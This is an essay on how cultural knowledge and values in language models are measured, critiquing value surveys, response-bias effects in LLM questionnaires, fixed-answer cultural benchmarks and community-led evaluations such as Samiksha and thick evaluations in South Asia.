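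Replication is a harder test because it doesn't depend on what one thinks of IBM. In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, Minkov and Kaasa (2021) used large samples from many nations and, like Hofstede, asked only about work. They found individualism versus collectivism again, but not uncertainty avoidance or masculinity, which they attribute to the logic of those two dimensions rather than to the data. The finding is serious because Minkov had been one of Hofstede's close collaborators.

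Scores have changed even for individualism, the dimension that replicates. Komisarof and Akaliyski (2025) report that scores based on Minkov's newer work put East Asian cultures near the midpoint of the scale or on the individualist side of it. A tester who averages a model's results over all six dimensions gives uncertainty avoidance and masculinity the same weight as individualism, which has much better support.

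Hofstede's defenders can also say that he designed his dimensions to describe nations, so critics are wrong to look for them in individuals. That is a fair defence, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the dimensions to a chatbot.

### One respondent is not a country

Suppose a survey has two questions, each answered from 1 to 10. In country A, three people answer 2 and 4, 3 and 3, and 4 and 2. In country B, three people answer 6 and 8, 7 and 7, and 8 and 6. Both questions average 3 in country A and 7 in country B. Because the two averages rise together across countries, a researcher could reasonably combine the questions into one dimension. But within each country, people who score higher on the first question score lower on the second.

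The ecological fallacy is treating a pattern among groups as if it described individuals. An example is reading a Ghanaian's personal score on Hofstede's questionnaire as a measure of how Ghanaian that person is. A model that answers as itself is also a single respondent. Asking it the same question 100 times gives a steadier average, but that average still describes one respondent rather than a society.

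Welzel and Inglehart's defence makes this difficulty worse for testers. In a passage Sokolov quotes, they say that their value patterns emerge "first and foremost—and sometimes solely—at the group level", and they had long acknowledged that the items correlate only weakly among individuals within a country. If so, failed tests on individuals are no reason to reject the map of countries, but there is also no reason to think that one respondent's position on the map reflects a trait of that respondent. A tester can still say that a model's ten answers, combined by the map's formula, give a total close to Germany's, but needs separate evidence that the answers correlate to say that the model holds "self-expression values".

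One could argue that a language model resembles a population more than a person, because it learned from the writing of millions of people. Researchers can test this by checking whether models' answers have the same structure as people's answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) did so with 37 models and several questionnaires about work. The structure held for the questions on work performance. On a 17-question scale of engagement at work, the match with the human pattern averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect. Chance alone averaged 0.76, and only 27 of the 37 models clearly beat it. Answers can therefore look realistic but lack the structure that would justify adding them into a score.

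### Questions keyed in opposite directions

Personality questionnaires can check whether respondents react to the content of a question by including items keyed in opposite directions. Agreeing with a forward-keyed neuroticism item, such as "I worry about things", indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. An anxious person should agree with the forward items and disagree with the reverse ones. Someone who tends to agree with everything, or to choose high numbers, will give high ratings to both. This tendency to answer in one direction regardless of content is called a response bias.

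Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, and compared them with 20,993 people. They describe a respondent's average answers as

$$\text{forward} = \theta + b, \qquad \text{reverse} = 2m - \theta + b$$

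where $\theta$ is the trait, $b$ the bias and $m$ the midpoint of the scale. On a five-point scale, whose midpoint is 3, a person with a trait of 4 and no bias averages 4 on forward items and 2 on reverse items. A model with a trait of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages will have low reverse averages, and the correlation between the two will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, it will be positive.

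Among people, the correlations for the five personality traits ran from −0.69 to −0.82. Among models, they ran from +0.61 to +0.81. From a correlation $\rho$, the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias is

$$\pi_b = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, the correlation was +0.68 among models, which gives a bias share of 84%, and −0.82 among people, which gives 9%. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of those between people.

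Five small or mid-sized models gave the same number to every item, but leaving them out only lowered the correlations to between +0.55 and +0.74. Leaving out reverse items that contained a "not" made almost no difference. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten commercial models did better. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones, so the bias isn't just a tendency to agree with the user.

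These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's answer is bias. If training had given all 56 models the same personality, even a small bias would account for most of the remaining differences. Meyer and colleagues' estimates make that less likely, because most models were near the midpoint of every trait. Their study covered personality and attitudes to risk, not cultural values, and the models answered as themselves at temperature 0, so a model asked to answer as an average Ghanaian may behave differently.

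The bias also makes a poor questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 scales and tasks, the models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61 where few or no items were reverse-keyed, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, the correlation fell to about zero. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a similar result from an earlier experiment by Dorner and colleagues. Three models agreed with opposite statements, and their answers lacked the five-trait structure found in people, even where the usual reliability figure looked good.

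How much a response bias affects a cultural test depends on the scoring. Because Hofstede's formulas subtract one answer from another, a bias that adds the same amount to every answer cancels out. The Inglehart–Welzel map is less protected. A model that tends to choose high numbers would rate God as more important and homosexuality as more justifiable, which would move it towards traditional values on one axis and self-expression values on the other. Its preference for high numbers would then be mistaken for an unusual culture.

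Other evidence suggests that the names of human scales may not describe how models differ. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that they differed mainly along one dimension. If cultural questionnaires behave the same way, a model's six Hofstede scores may contain much less than six separate pieces of information. Wightman and colleagues add that models were probably trained on the World Values Survey's questions and published results, so their answers may be partly recalled from it.

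*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) holds that researchers cannot directly compare two groups' scores until they have shown scalar invariance, or its equivalent for rating scales. It also warns that if the expected structure does not appear, the reason may be an unsuitable method rather than the absence of the trait. *Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed for AI, similarly argues that without invariance, either the test is flawed or personality, if models have one, works differently in them.

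Testers could also apply Welzel's alternative standard, prediction, to models by asking only whether a model's score predicts its behaviour, without assuming that the score measures a trait. The results so far are discouraging. In research that Didenko and colleagues cite, models' stated values correlated below 0.3 with what they did in a donation task.

### How far the charge of an imposed etic holds

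The emancipative values index is close to an imposed etic, one culture's measure applied to others as if it were universal. Sokolov argues that it is a normative measure, because it records how far a country's answers are from the ideal of a liberal and equal society. A low score for Ghana would show how far Ghanaians' answers fall short of that ideal, but not which distinctions matter to them. A model could get the same score as Ghana for reasons that no Ghanaian would recognise.

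However, failed invariance alone does not prove the charge. A bad translation or answers crowded at one end of a scale can also cause it. Sokolov also found inconsistent loadings among the three Western zones, so the problem isn't only that Western questions work poorly elsewhere. The items on divorce, abortion and homosexuality held up across all the countries in the survey, and questions on free elections, civil rights and women's equality had positive loadings in nearly all of them. Schwartz's values have also done better than the map's axes, at least in Europe, where studies cited by Wightman and colleagues found metric invariance.

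The charge is therefore strong against a combined score that a tester presents as one trait with the same meaning everywhere, and weaker against single questions and plain national averages. It is strongest when the respondent is a model. Hofstede's questionnaire, for example, asks what kind of boss respondents would like, but a model has no boss. Researchers have less evidence that the questionnaire works for models than they have for any country.

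Someone testing the chatbot in Ghana can avoid much of the problem by reporting the answers question by question, next to the share of Ghanaians who gave each answer. To check for bias, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale labels on half the items, which takes less work than writing reversed statements, though nobody has tested it yet. Neither step shows what Ghanaians had in mind when they answered, so the tester should also ask some of them to explain in their own words what each question means.

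## Writing cultural questions with fixed answers

Testers can repair a test that outsiders wrote by asking Ghanaians what a survey question means to them. They can also have people from a culture write the questions, supply the answers or both from the start. The format is usually the same for every culture. Each question has an answer key, the set of answers counted as correct, so a computer can do the marking. These tests combine emic and etic standards, since members of the culture provide the content but researchers decide the format of the questions and answers in advance.

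### The same questions in sixteen places

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), one of the first large tests of this kind, covers everyday facts that people seldom write down, such as what families eat on birthdays. At least two native annotators from each of 16 countries and regions wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects, such as food and family. The researchers removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one place. They turned the rest into 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", then inserted each country's name and had native speakers translate the questions.

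Five people from each place answered every question, each giving up to three short answers. One or two annotators per place then removed nonsensical answers and merged variants such as "sleep" and "go to bed". On average, the most common answer to a question came from about three of the five people, so insiders agreed only moderately. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches an answer that any of the five gave.

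Averaged over 16 models, including GPT-4, scores in the local language were 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 42% for North Korea and 12% for Ethiopia. Language explains some of this gap, because the models did better on Ethiopia in English than in Amharic. Comparing the two Koreas largely avoids that problem, and GPT-4 still scored 31.6 percentage points higher on the South. However, Myung and colleagues could find very few North Koreans, and a South Korean researcher inspected the data.

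The scores alone don't show what kind of mistakes a model makes. People who read GPT-4's wrong answers judged 48% of those about Ethiopia to be stereotypical. For West Java, GPT-4 often answered questions about food with "seblak", a famous local dish, whatever the occasion.

Dropping questions that fit only one place makes the scores comparable, but it also removes much of what is distinctive about each place. A question about which relatives wear red at an Asante funeral, for example, would have been dropped. The multiple-choice version also drops any question that an annotator from even one country marked as not applicable there.

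### Keeping only what insiders agree on

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) let its question writers choose their own subjects. It followed a smaller project, *CulturalTeaming* (2024), which collected 252 questions on 34 cultures from 45 people in one-hour workshops. For *CulturalBench*, writers described something from daily life, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. An AI helper turned each description into a four-option question, which the writers tried on a model and revised to make it harder. Because the writers chose the subjects, these differed by country, with food making up 39% of the Italian questions and religion 24% of the Israeli ones.

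Five people from the relevant region then checked each question. They had to hold the region's nationality and have lived mainly there before age 18. They could choose more than one option. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five chose the same answer. This left 1,696 of the more than 3,000 questions, covering 45 regions.

Some of the discarded questions were presumably bad, but others may have been good questions about customs on which people differ, such as how much to give at a funeral. The four-out-of-five rule makes the answer key dependable but also makes each culture look more uniform than it is, which is one of the six faults that AlKhamissi and colleagues listed.

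CulturalBench has two formats. In the easy one, a model picks one of four options. In the hard one, it sees each option separately, labels it true or false, and must get all four right. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on the easy version and 61.4% on the hard one, while the human score was 92.4% on both.

Chiu and colleagues suspected that models could guess the answers in the easy version. They tested this with a program that ignored the question and picked the option whose words were most closely associated with the country's name. It got 40.4% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a multiple-choice score partly measures word association.

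But much of the drop in the hard version comes from requiring a model to get all four true-or-false judgments right. If it is right on 88.5% of individual judgments and its errors are independent, it gets all four right 0.885⁴, or about 61%, of the time. The identical human scores suggest that people answered only once. If they were the same five people whose votes made the key, their score was bound to be high, because at least four of them had to agree on every question.

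Models averaged 20.9% on the 142 questions with more than one correct answer and 49.6% on those with only one, whereas the gap for humans was only 6.1 points. Both kinds of question require four judgments, so the number of judgments doesn't explain the difference. For example, when asked which utensils Chinese people usually use, a model may accept chopsticks and reject spoons, although people use both.

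### Situations instead of facts

*Kalahi* (Montalan, Ngui and colleagues, 2024), named after the Filipino word for someone of the same people or origin, tested whether models respond to situations as an average Filipino would. Four native speakers, working with three linguists and research experts, wrote 84 prompts and several answers to each. Seventeen people in three focus groups then criticised the drafts, pointing out that the best answer often depends on a person's income, religion or relationship to the others involved. The team added such details and expanded the set to 150 prompts.

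In one prompt, a housewife asks a saleslady where the umbrellas are, and the saleslady points her mouth to the right. To tell the housewife what to do, a model has to recognise the gesture as a direction. In another, a nine-year-old's grandmother holds out her hand at a family reunion. The best answer is to take it gently and place it against the forehead, a gesture called *mano*. Shaking her hand would be reasonable in many other countries but counts as wrong here.

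Three native speakers who had not worked on the test picked the best answer 89.1% of the time. The best of nine small models (about seven to nine billion parameters), SeaLLMs 3, scored 46.0%, and random choice would give 24.3%. Montalan and colleagues report that models built to support Filipino generally did better, but Llama 3.1, which was not presented as supporting Filipino, scored higher than three of the four that were.

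The people and the models also did different tasks. The people chose from a list of answers. For the models, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the prompt, without showing it the list. This avoids any effect of the order of the options, but a model that would choose the right answer from a list might still assign a higher probability to a wrong one because its wording is more common. The 43-point gap therefore doesn't measure cultural ignorance alone.

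In one of the team's own examples, a parent who is not rich asks what to do about an eight-year-old with severe flu, and Llama 3.1 suggests taking the child to hospital. Montalan and colleagues call this culturally irrelevant because lower- and middle-income Filipinos would not think of it first, given the cost. That may accurately describe what people do, but it is a poor standard for medical advice, because parents who can barely afford a hospital may still want to know when a child needs one. An answer key for advice should record what people would accept as good advice, even if they may not follow it themselves.

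These Filipinos had also grown up or spent most of their lives in Metro Manila, as the researchers acknowledge, so the claim applies only to the capital.

### Asking without naming the country

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, object that questions about what people "usually" do invite generalisations, often the ones a tourist would make. Templates shared across countries also produce questions that don't fit the culture, such as a BLEnD question asking for the main Thanksgiving dish in China. Other tests rely on famous novelists and works of art, which are covered in the online text every model is trained on. Chatbot users don't normally add "in Portugal" to their questions, so a test that names the country gives the model help it would not normally get from users.

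The guidelines for writers require short factual questions with one correct answer, which anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know. Questions must not name the country and should avoid proper names. The answer should differ from the one a Brazilian would give, and ideally ChatGPT should answer incorrectly. Approved examples include questions about the year of the republican revolution and the "capital of stone soup". Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions. A separate team removed duplicates and checked the rest against the guidelines, leaving 327 questions.

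Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 35.8% of them correctly, and 77.7% when it was instructed to assume a Portuguese context. The instruction made almost no difference on 232 questions the team had adapted from BLEnD, because those questions already indicated a Portuguese context. Gemini scored about 55% on them with or without the instruction.

So Gemini could answer most of the questions correctly, but it did not by default treat a question in European Portuguese as coming from Portugal. This is a weakness in a chatbot for Portuguese users, but little of it comes from a lack of cultural knowledge, and a one-line instruction removes much of it.

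The same distinction matters for the claim that the new test separates specialised models from general ones. Gervásio 70B, a version of Llama further trained in Portuguese, beat the original by 14 points on the new test without the instruction, but by less than 2 on the BLEnD questions. The smaller Gervásio beat its original by only 1.5 points, or about five questions. With the instruction, both Llama models did slightly better than their Gervásio versions. The further training seems to have taught the larger model to assume that questions are about Portugal without teaching it more about the country, much as Agarwal and colleagues found with Indian models.

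The questions also still resemble encyclopedia questions, because requiring a single indisputable fact favours dates and rulers. One approved question is "Who was the first king?" Branco and colleagues report no score for Portuguese people, so it is unclear whether everyone who went to school in Portugal knows the year of the first legislative elections after the dictatorship. Looking for questions that ChatGPT fails, as CulturalBench also did with the model it used, makes it easier to tell models apart, but the scores then understate how often a model is right about ordinary matters.

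### Two decisions in one answer

An answer key can also treat one reply as the answer to two different questions. NormAd tests etiquette with 2,615 short stories. For each story, a model judges whether a character's action is acceptable, answering yes, no or neither. The prompt gives a specific rule, a country with an abstract value, or just a country. Models are less accurate when the prompt gives less information, which looks like a lack of cultural knowledge.

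Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, examined the 797 stories labelled "neither" in the answer key. NormAd pairs each of these stories with a rule from a different cultural cluster (a group of countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map) so that the rule does not apply. A model therefore has to decide whether the rule applies and, if it does, whether the action conforms to it. But models are asked only whether the action is acceptable, with no explanation of "neither".

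In one of these stories, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The attached rule, to dress neatly and not wear old or dirty clothes, has nothing to do with the story, so the answer in the key is "neither". GPT-5.6 gave that answer when the prompt included the rule. It answered "yes" when the prompt gave only the country, Peru, and the value of personal presentation, and "no" when the prompt gave only the country. Mistral-7B answered "yes" all three times.

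A Peruvian who read the last version might say yes because Maria was polite, or no if guests in Peru should not come early. She would have no reason to say "neither", which is correct only because of a rule about clothes that she has not seen. The story was also written for Austria, not Peru.

To separate the two decisions, Singh and colleagues asked two new questions. One was only about applicability: does the rule, or do the country's norms, bear on the action? The other was about conformity, and asked for a plain yes or no on the 1,818 stories where the rule does apply. They scored both with Youden's J:

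$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of stories with an irrelevant rule that the model classifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for stories with a relevant rule. A model that correctly classifies 80 of 100 stories with an irrelevant rule and 90 of 100 with a relevant one has a J of 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A model that always answers "does not apply" scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, the same as chance.

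The averages below are for seven models: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and five small open ones.

| What the prompt supplied | Applicability (J) | Conformity (J) | Accuracy on the original question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific rule | 0.629 | 0.876 | 78.4% |
| A country and a value | 0.237 | 0.679 | 61.2% |
| A country only | 0.045 | 0.534 | 54.6% |

Models given only a country could hardly tell which stories had an irrelevant rule. Nobody could have, because the country shown with those stories was incidental. The models could still judge fairly well whether an action was acceptable.

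The original score doesn't show this. A model that never answered "neither" could score at most 69.5%, by judging all 1,818 other stories correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash, given only the country, reached 94% of that maximum, although its score of 65.3% looks mediocre.

Explaining "neither" in the prompt helped mainly when the prompt also included the rule. Models recognised 33 percentage points more of the "neither" stories when they saw the rule and 12 points more when they saw only a country, but in both cases they made more mistakes on the other stories. When given only a country and four options that each stated whether the norm was relevant, models recognised 69% of the "neither" stories, but they also treated the norm as irrelevant in 59% of the stories where it applied.

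The two separate questions worked for GPT-5.6 and Gemini, but the small models still mixed up the decisions. When given the rule, they were on average 38 points more likely to say it did not apply if the action broke it than if the action followed it. Writing a short reason first reduced this gap from 56 to 15 points for Gemma-4B. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two scores separately, along with the gap. Their audit covers one benchmark and includes no human answers, but neither limit affects the central point that the prompt omits the rule the answer key depends on.

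A question about a funeral in Kumasi should also be split in two. The tester should first ask whether a custom applies to a colleague of the bereaved as well as to a relative, and then ask whether a particular gift follows that custom.

### One contributor and 117 founding dates

Even sound questions can add up to a misleading collection. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024 to test general factual accuracy, contains 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found that 128 of these questions are about Colombia. Of those, 117, or 2.7% of the whole test, are about when a municipality, such as Sonsón in Antioquia, was founded. They trace these 117 questions to one contributor but do not show the analysis behind that claim. They credit the team behind SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, with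 documenting the same problem.

Counted by country, 362 questions (8.4%) refer to the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Without Colombia, 234 (5.4%) remain. A question is counted if it mentions Colombia, whatever it asks and whoever wrote it. A model that had memorised a list of Colombian founding dates, and had no other information about the Global South, would get 32% of the 362 questions right. It could not answer questions about what people in Sonsón eat or what they tell their children about the place's history before its official founding date. Counting questions by subject and writer as well as by country would have revealed the cluster of questions about founding dates.

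The audit also covers Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous replies. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared in one conversation. This is good evidence that the users are unrepresentative, although language is only a rough guide to culture, since many Indians and Nigerians type in English. Zahra and colleagues also conclude that Arena ranks what English-speaking early adopters prefer, but their evidence doesn't fully support this because they examined users' prompts and not their votes.

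They used a program to score every SimpleQA question on a rubric that they had devised without the communities concerned. The rubric has six criteria, each scored from 0 to 2, and a higher total means that a question leaves less room for other cultures' knowledge. On three of the criteria, the results do not fit the definitions.

| Criterion | Definitions | Scores | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 1: mainly English, but alternatives exist; 2: only English archives can answer | 1 for every question | The article also says that every question requires English-language archives |
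| Single truth | 0: acknowledges variability; 2: demands exactly one answer | 0 for 76% of questions | SimpleQA accepts only questions with one answer |
| Global South | 0: presents its knowledge on its own terms; 2: leaves it out or frames it as a colonial grant | 0 for 92.1% of questions | Only 8.4% of questions refer to the Global South |

The totals have problems too. Every question scores at least 1 because of the first criterion, yet the article reports averages of 0.83 for questions about the Global North and 0.66 for those with no location. Its three geographic groups add up to all 4,326 questions, although one of them should exclude the 128 on Colombia. On two of the six criteria, two human raters agreed less than expected by chance, even after discussing their disagreements.

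The average total of 1.78 out of 12 is therefore weak evidence. Zahra and colleagues compare it with 0.64 for 50 questions of their own, but they wrote those questions to show that the rubric could give low scores. The finding about Colombia doesn't depend on the rubric, because anyone can download SimpleQA and count the questions.

### The charge of trivia

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue in *Culture is Not Trivia* that choosing better questions would not solve the problem, because people continually remake a culture as they talk and act, so no fixed list of facts can capture it. Meaning also depends on the occasion. The word "bird" may bring a robin to mind in a test, but at an American Thanksgiving dinner it means the turkey. In their survey of 57 papers on culture and language technology, 28% listed as a limitation that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within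 a group, and 12% that their data could not capture changes in a culture over time.

Zhou and colleagues also question what kind of knowledge a cultural fact is. A woman calling a fizzy drink "pop" is some evidence that she comes from the American Midwest. But the statement that Midwesterners say "pop" is a belief about Midwesterners, and people may keep sharing it after it stops being true. They conclude that systems which collect cultural facts from online discussion mainly collect stereotypes.

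The argument is about text from the internet, but it also applies to BLEnD, because someone who reports what people in her country usually eat on birthdays is stating a belief about other people. A tester could reduce this problem by asking her what she ate on her last birthday.

*Culture is Everywhere* criticises the "trivia-centered paradigm" for missing how people interact. For example, Koreans often begin an email to a superior with a remark about the season or the weather. A chatbot that exclaims "Good question!" in informal Korean is grammatical but sounds awkward, and one user who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant felt a little offended when it began speaking informally. A question with a one-word answer would not show whether a chatbot follows such conventions. The article also objects that accuracy scores assume one correct answer and penalise others that people in the culture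 accept, such as "spoon" when the answer key lists only "chopsticks".

These critics are right that a high score doesn't show that a model can behave appropriately. But *Culture is Everywhere* itself accepts that factual knowledge matters and that benchmarks are useful for comparing models. Once an answer key exists, marking another model's answers costs almost nothing, while interviewing people in Kumasi about every reply from every new model would be expensive. Like value surveys, a shared set of questions also lets testers compare many places, as Myung and colleagues did, and repeat the test on later models.

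Fixed answers can also show differences between systems that matter for a practical decision. NormAd includes 22 stories in which someone breaks a Latin American custom about gifts. When the prompt named only the country, GPT-5.6 accepted the breach in 19 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted it in one. A company choosing between the two for advice on gifts in Latin America would have good reason to look more closely at GPT-5.6, but should first have local people check the answer key for the 22 stories.

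If the questions are sound, failing them is more informative than passing. A chatbot that doesn't know that colleagues in Kumasi give money at a funeral can't advise on how much to give, and a tester can reject it without recruiting judges. A chatbot that answers every question correctly may still tell a junior clerk to hand the money to the wrong relative, or suggest condolences that no clerk could use.

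## Having communities set the criteria

No answer key could list every good way to offer condolences, so a tester judging a chatbot's condolences needs criteria. Those criteria are emic only to the extent that people in Kumasi set them, rather than apply someone else's checklist.

### Three degrees of participation

At the lowest level of participation, members of a culture answer questions researchers chose, as people in sixteen places did for BLEnD. At the next level, they choose the topics, as CulturalBench's writers did, but researchers still decide what makes an answer right. At the highest level, members also define what counts as good.

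An example from Hawaiʻi shows why the last step matters. Asked about Captain James Cook's relationship with the islands, ChatGPT replied that Hawaiians welcomed him at first, that tensions grew and that he died there in 1779. The answer would pass a fact-check, but *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a failure because it omits Cook's attempt to kidnap the ruling chief Kalaniʻōpuʻu and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians.

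Researchers held four workshops in which 22 public school educators on Oʻahu designed tools for checking AI output. Like users elsewhere, the educators wanted to see the sources of an answer, but they also wanted to trace the genealogy of those sources, because genealogy is central to Hawaiian cultural practice. The researchers would not have learned this by asking the educators to rate ChatGPT's answers for accuracy.

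### Five criteria from South Asia

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, introduced thick evaluation by asking people in South Asia to judge AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. They worked with 11 people in Sri Lanka, 11 in Pakistan and 15 in India. Local research partners recruited the participants, looking for differences among them that mattered in each country. Hindus, for instance, are a minority in Sri Lanka and Pakistan but not in India.

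Each participant first wrote prompts that combined an identity with a local place or event, such as Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. A researcher generated the images, and the participants commented alone on those from their own prompts, before hearing anyone else's opinions. The researchers deliberately did not define a "good" representation. The participants then met in four-hour workshops to compare their judgments and try to improve the images with new prompts.

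The researchers then sorted the comments and workshop transcripts into five criteria.

| Criterion | The fault | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A particular physical thing looks wrong | Participants could not get a correct image of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Things that give a place its identity are absent | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never showed beaches |
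| Specificity | Details belong to another group or region | Long dresses and hijabs in a Pakistani scene looked Arab |
| Coherence | The elements do not belong together | A Sinhalese new year scene had Tamil clothing and Chinese-looking lanterns |
| Connotation | The image suggests something that people object to | Every man in the pictures of Pakistan had a beard, which recalled Western stereotypes |

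An outsider could check a picture of the Lotus Tower for incorrectness by comparing it with a photograph. Judging coherence takes more knowledge, because a picture can be wrong even when each object in it is drawn perfectly. One participant objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at a Press Club in Pakistan, because women go there to protest and these looked as if they were at a picnic.

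Connotation often depends on a whole set of images. If every man in a set has a beard, the set suggests that all Pakistani men do, which a single picture of a bearded man would not. When participants in Pakistan argued about pictures of women in traditional clothes, one defended the clothes as representative of the culture. Another replied that one image in four could show a woman from "a modern society". A tester can check for this only by looking at all four images together.

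Whether an image was good also depended on its purpose and the region it showed. One participant asked whether the group wanted pictures of their city without its electricity poles. Another thought that ambassadors would want such pictures, but that residents wanted to see the poles and the stray cats. A woman from Kashmir pointed out that adding women in hijabs might make a set of images more diverse elsewhere, but in her region it would show only the majority. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who were not Muslim.

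The participants chose the topics and judged the images by their own standards, but the researchers grouped the complaints and named the criteria. Another team might have grouped them differently, and Qadri and colleagues do not claim that the list holds outside the places they studied. The list would be an imposed etic if it were applied unchanged in Kumasi. It is more useful there as a set of interview questions, such as what is missing from a picture of a funeral or what does not belong in it.

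### Health questions in three Indian languages

Samiksha involves communities in evaluating chatbots' written answers. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot on health advice that ran from June to August 2025. The partners were Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI governance, and Karya, an Indian organisation that provides paid digital work to people with few opportunities.

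The researchers first interviewed five civil society groups that work on health, most of which had already deployed a chatbot. The groups described what people ask and what makes a reply helpful or harmful. From this, the researchers drew up eight topics, such as maternal health and elderly care, plus a category for everything else.

Fifteen paid workers, five each for Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, then wrote 810 queries. Many involve families as well as medicine. One woman who had given birth by Caesarean six years earlier wrote that everyone was telling her to have another child, and asked whether she could have a normal delivery. Another query was about what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed a baby immediately but hospital doctors prevent it.

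The workers' queries reflected their own concerns, but the researchers' examples also influenced what they wrote. A sample question about snakebites led to several about rat bites. The workers were 19 to 36 years old, all used chatbots regularly, and all but one had studied beyond high school. They could write good questions about an elderly parent's diet, but they could not represent the parent, or villagers who have never used a chatbot.

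The models Sarvam-M, Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (405 billion) answered the queries. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had helped write the queries, rated the answers "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four criteria: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, perceived accuracy, and completeness without wordiness. They also compared answers in pairs and recorded spoken explanations for their choices. Overall they preferred Qwen3, with Sarvam-M second and Llama last.

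The four criteria left out much of what the civil society groups had asked for. The groups wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, to reassure people without prescribing, and to take their families into account. Hamna and colleagues reduced this advice to criteria that people without medical training could apply to a single reply. None of the four mentions a family, a custom or India, so a tester in Norway could use them unchanged. The raters had more control in the paired comparisons, where they chose the answer they preferred, without guidelines on what made an answer good.

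Personal preference is a poor guide to medical accuracy, however, and the raters said accuracy was hard to judge. One query was about whether eating papaya leaves helps with dengue. A rater who believes it does may think a medically correct reply is wrong. Her opinion can show whether people like her would accept the advice, but a doctor has to check whether it is safe.

Model judges did not solve this problem. When GPT-4o and Sarvam-M scored the same answers, their scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the human ratings. Both models gave nearly every answer a high score, while the human raters marked answers down for missing information and small factual errors.

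Workers received modest pay of 10 rupees for each query and 20 for each rating task, so writing 810 queries cost 8,100 rupees. Each query had three answers, which made 2,430 answers to rate and 2,430 pairs to compare. If each task was done only once, the ratings cost 97,200 rupees, for a total of about 105,000 rupees, or roughly $1,200. This estimate leaves out training, coordination and the researchers' time, and the civil society groups were not paid.

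The partners have since expanded Samiksha to 11 languages. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports over 20,000 queries in four subject areas, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports more than 25,000 in six, and over 100,000 human evaluations. For the larger version, the partners added a stage in which experts and civil society groups check a sample of the ratings, which partly addresses the problem with accuracy.

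The Collective Intelligence Project illustrates the need for such tests with the example of a woman who asks, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law. A better reply, modelled on the advice of a helpline counsellor in New Delhi, offers a confidential number where someone will speak her language. The legal reply is accurate, and raters might also judge it relevant if they did not notice that she was asking about safety.

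### Turning wishes into a checklist

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) tried to keep more of the members' own criteria in a form that software could apply. They worked with ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Researchers from these communities chose six objects: a guide cane, a braille notetaker, the Pallanguzhi board game, the Mridangam drum, the Kasavu saree and the Chundan Vallam racing boat.

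In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at real photographs and images from Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL·E 3, or heard descriptions of them. They said whether each picture could represent the object to the public, explained why, and listed what mattered most. The researchers separated visible features from the reasons behind them and turned the features into yes-or-no criteria. They dropped any feature that participants disagreed about or considered less important. Each object had five to ten criteria, and an image had to meet all of them to pass.

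For the guide cane, participants wanted one that a blind person could use, so the rubric requires a long, straight stick with white sections and a tip at the bottom. The rubric also excludes wooden walking sticks and candy-cane stripes, because participants objected to pictures that could be mistaken for objects used mainly by sighted people. For the braille notetaker, they preferred a braille keyboard because it gives more prominence to reading and writing by touch. Many real notetakers have an ordinary keyboard, so a collection of accurate photographs could not have revealed this preference.

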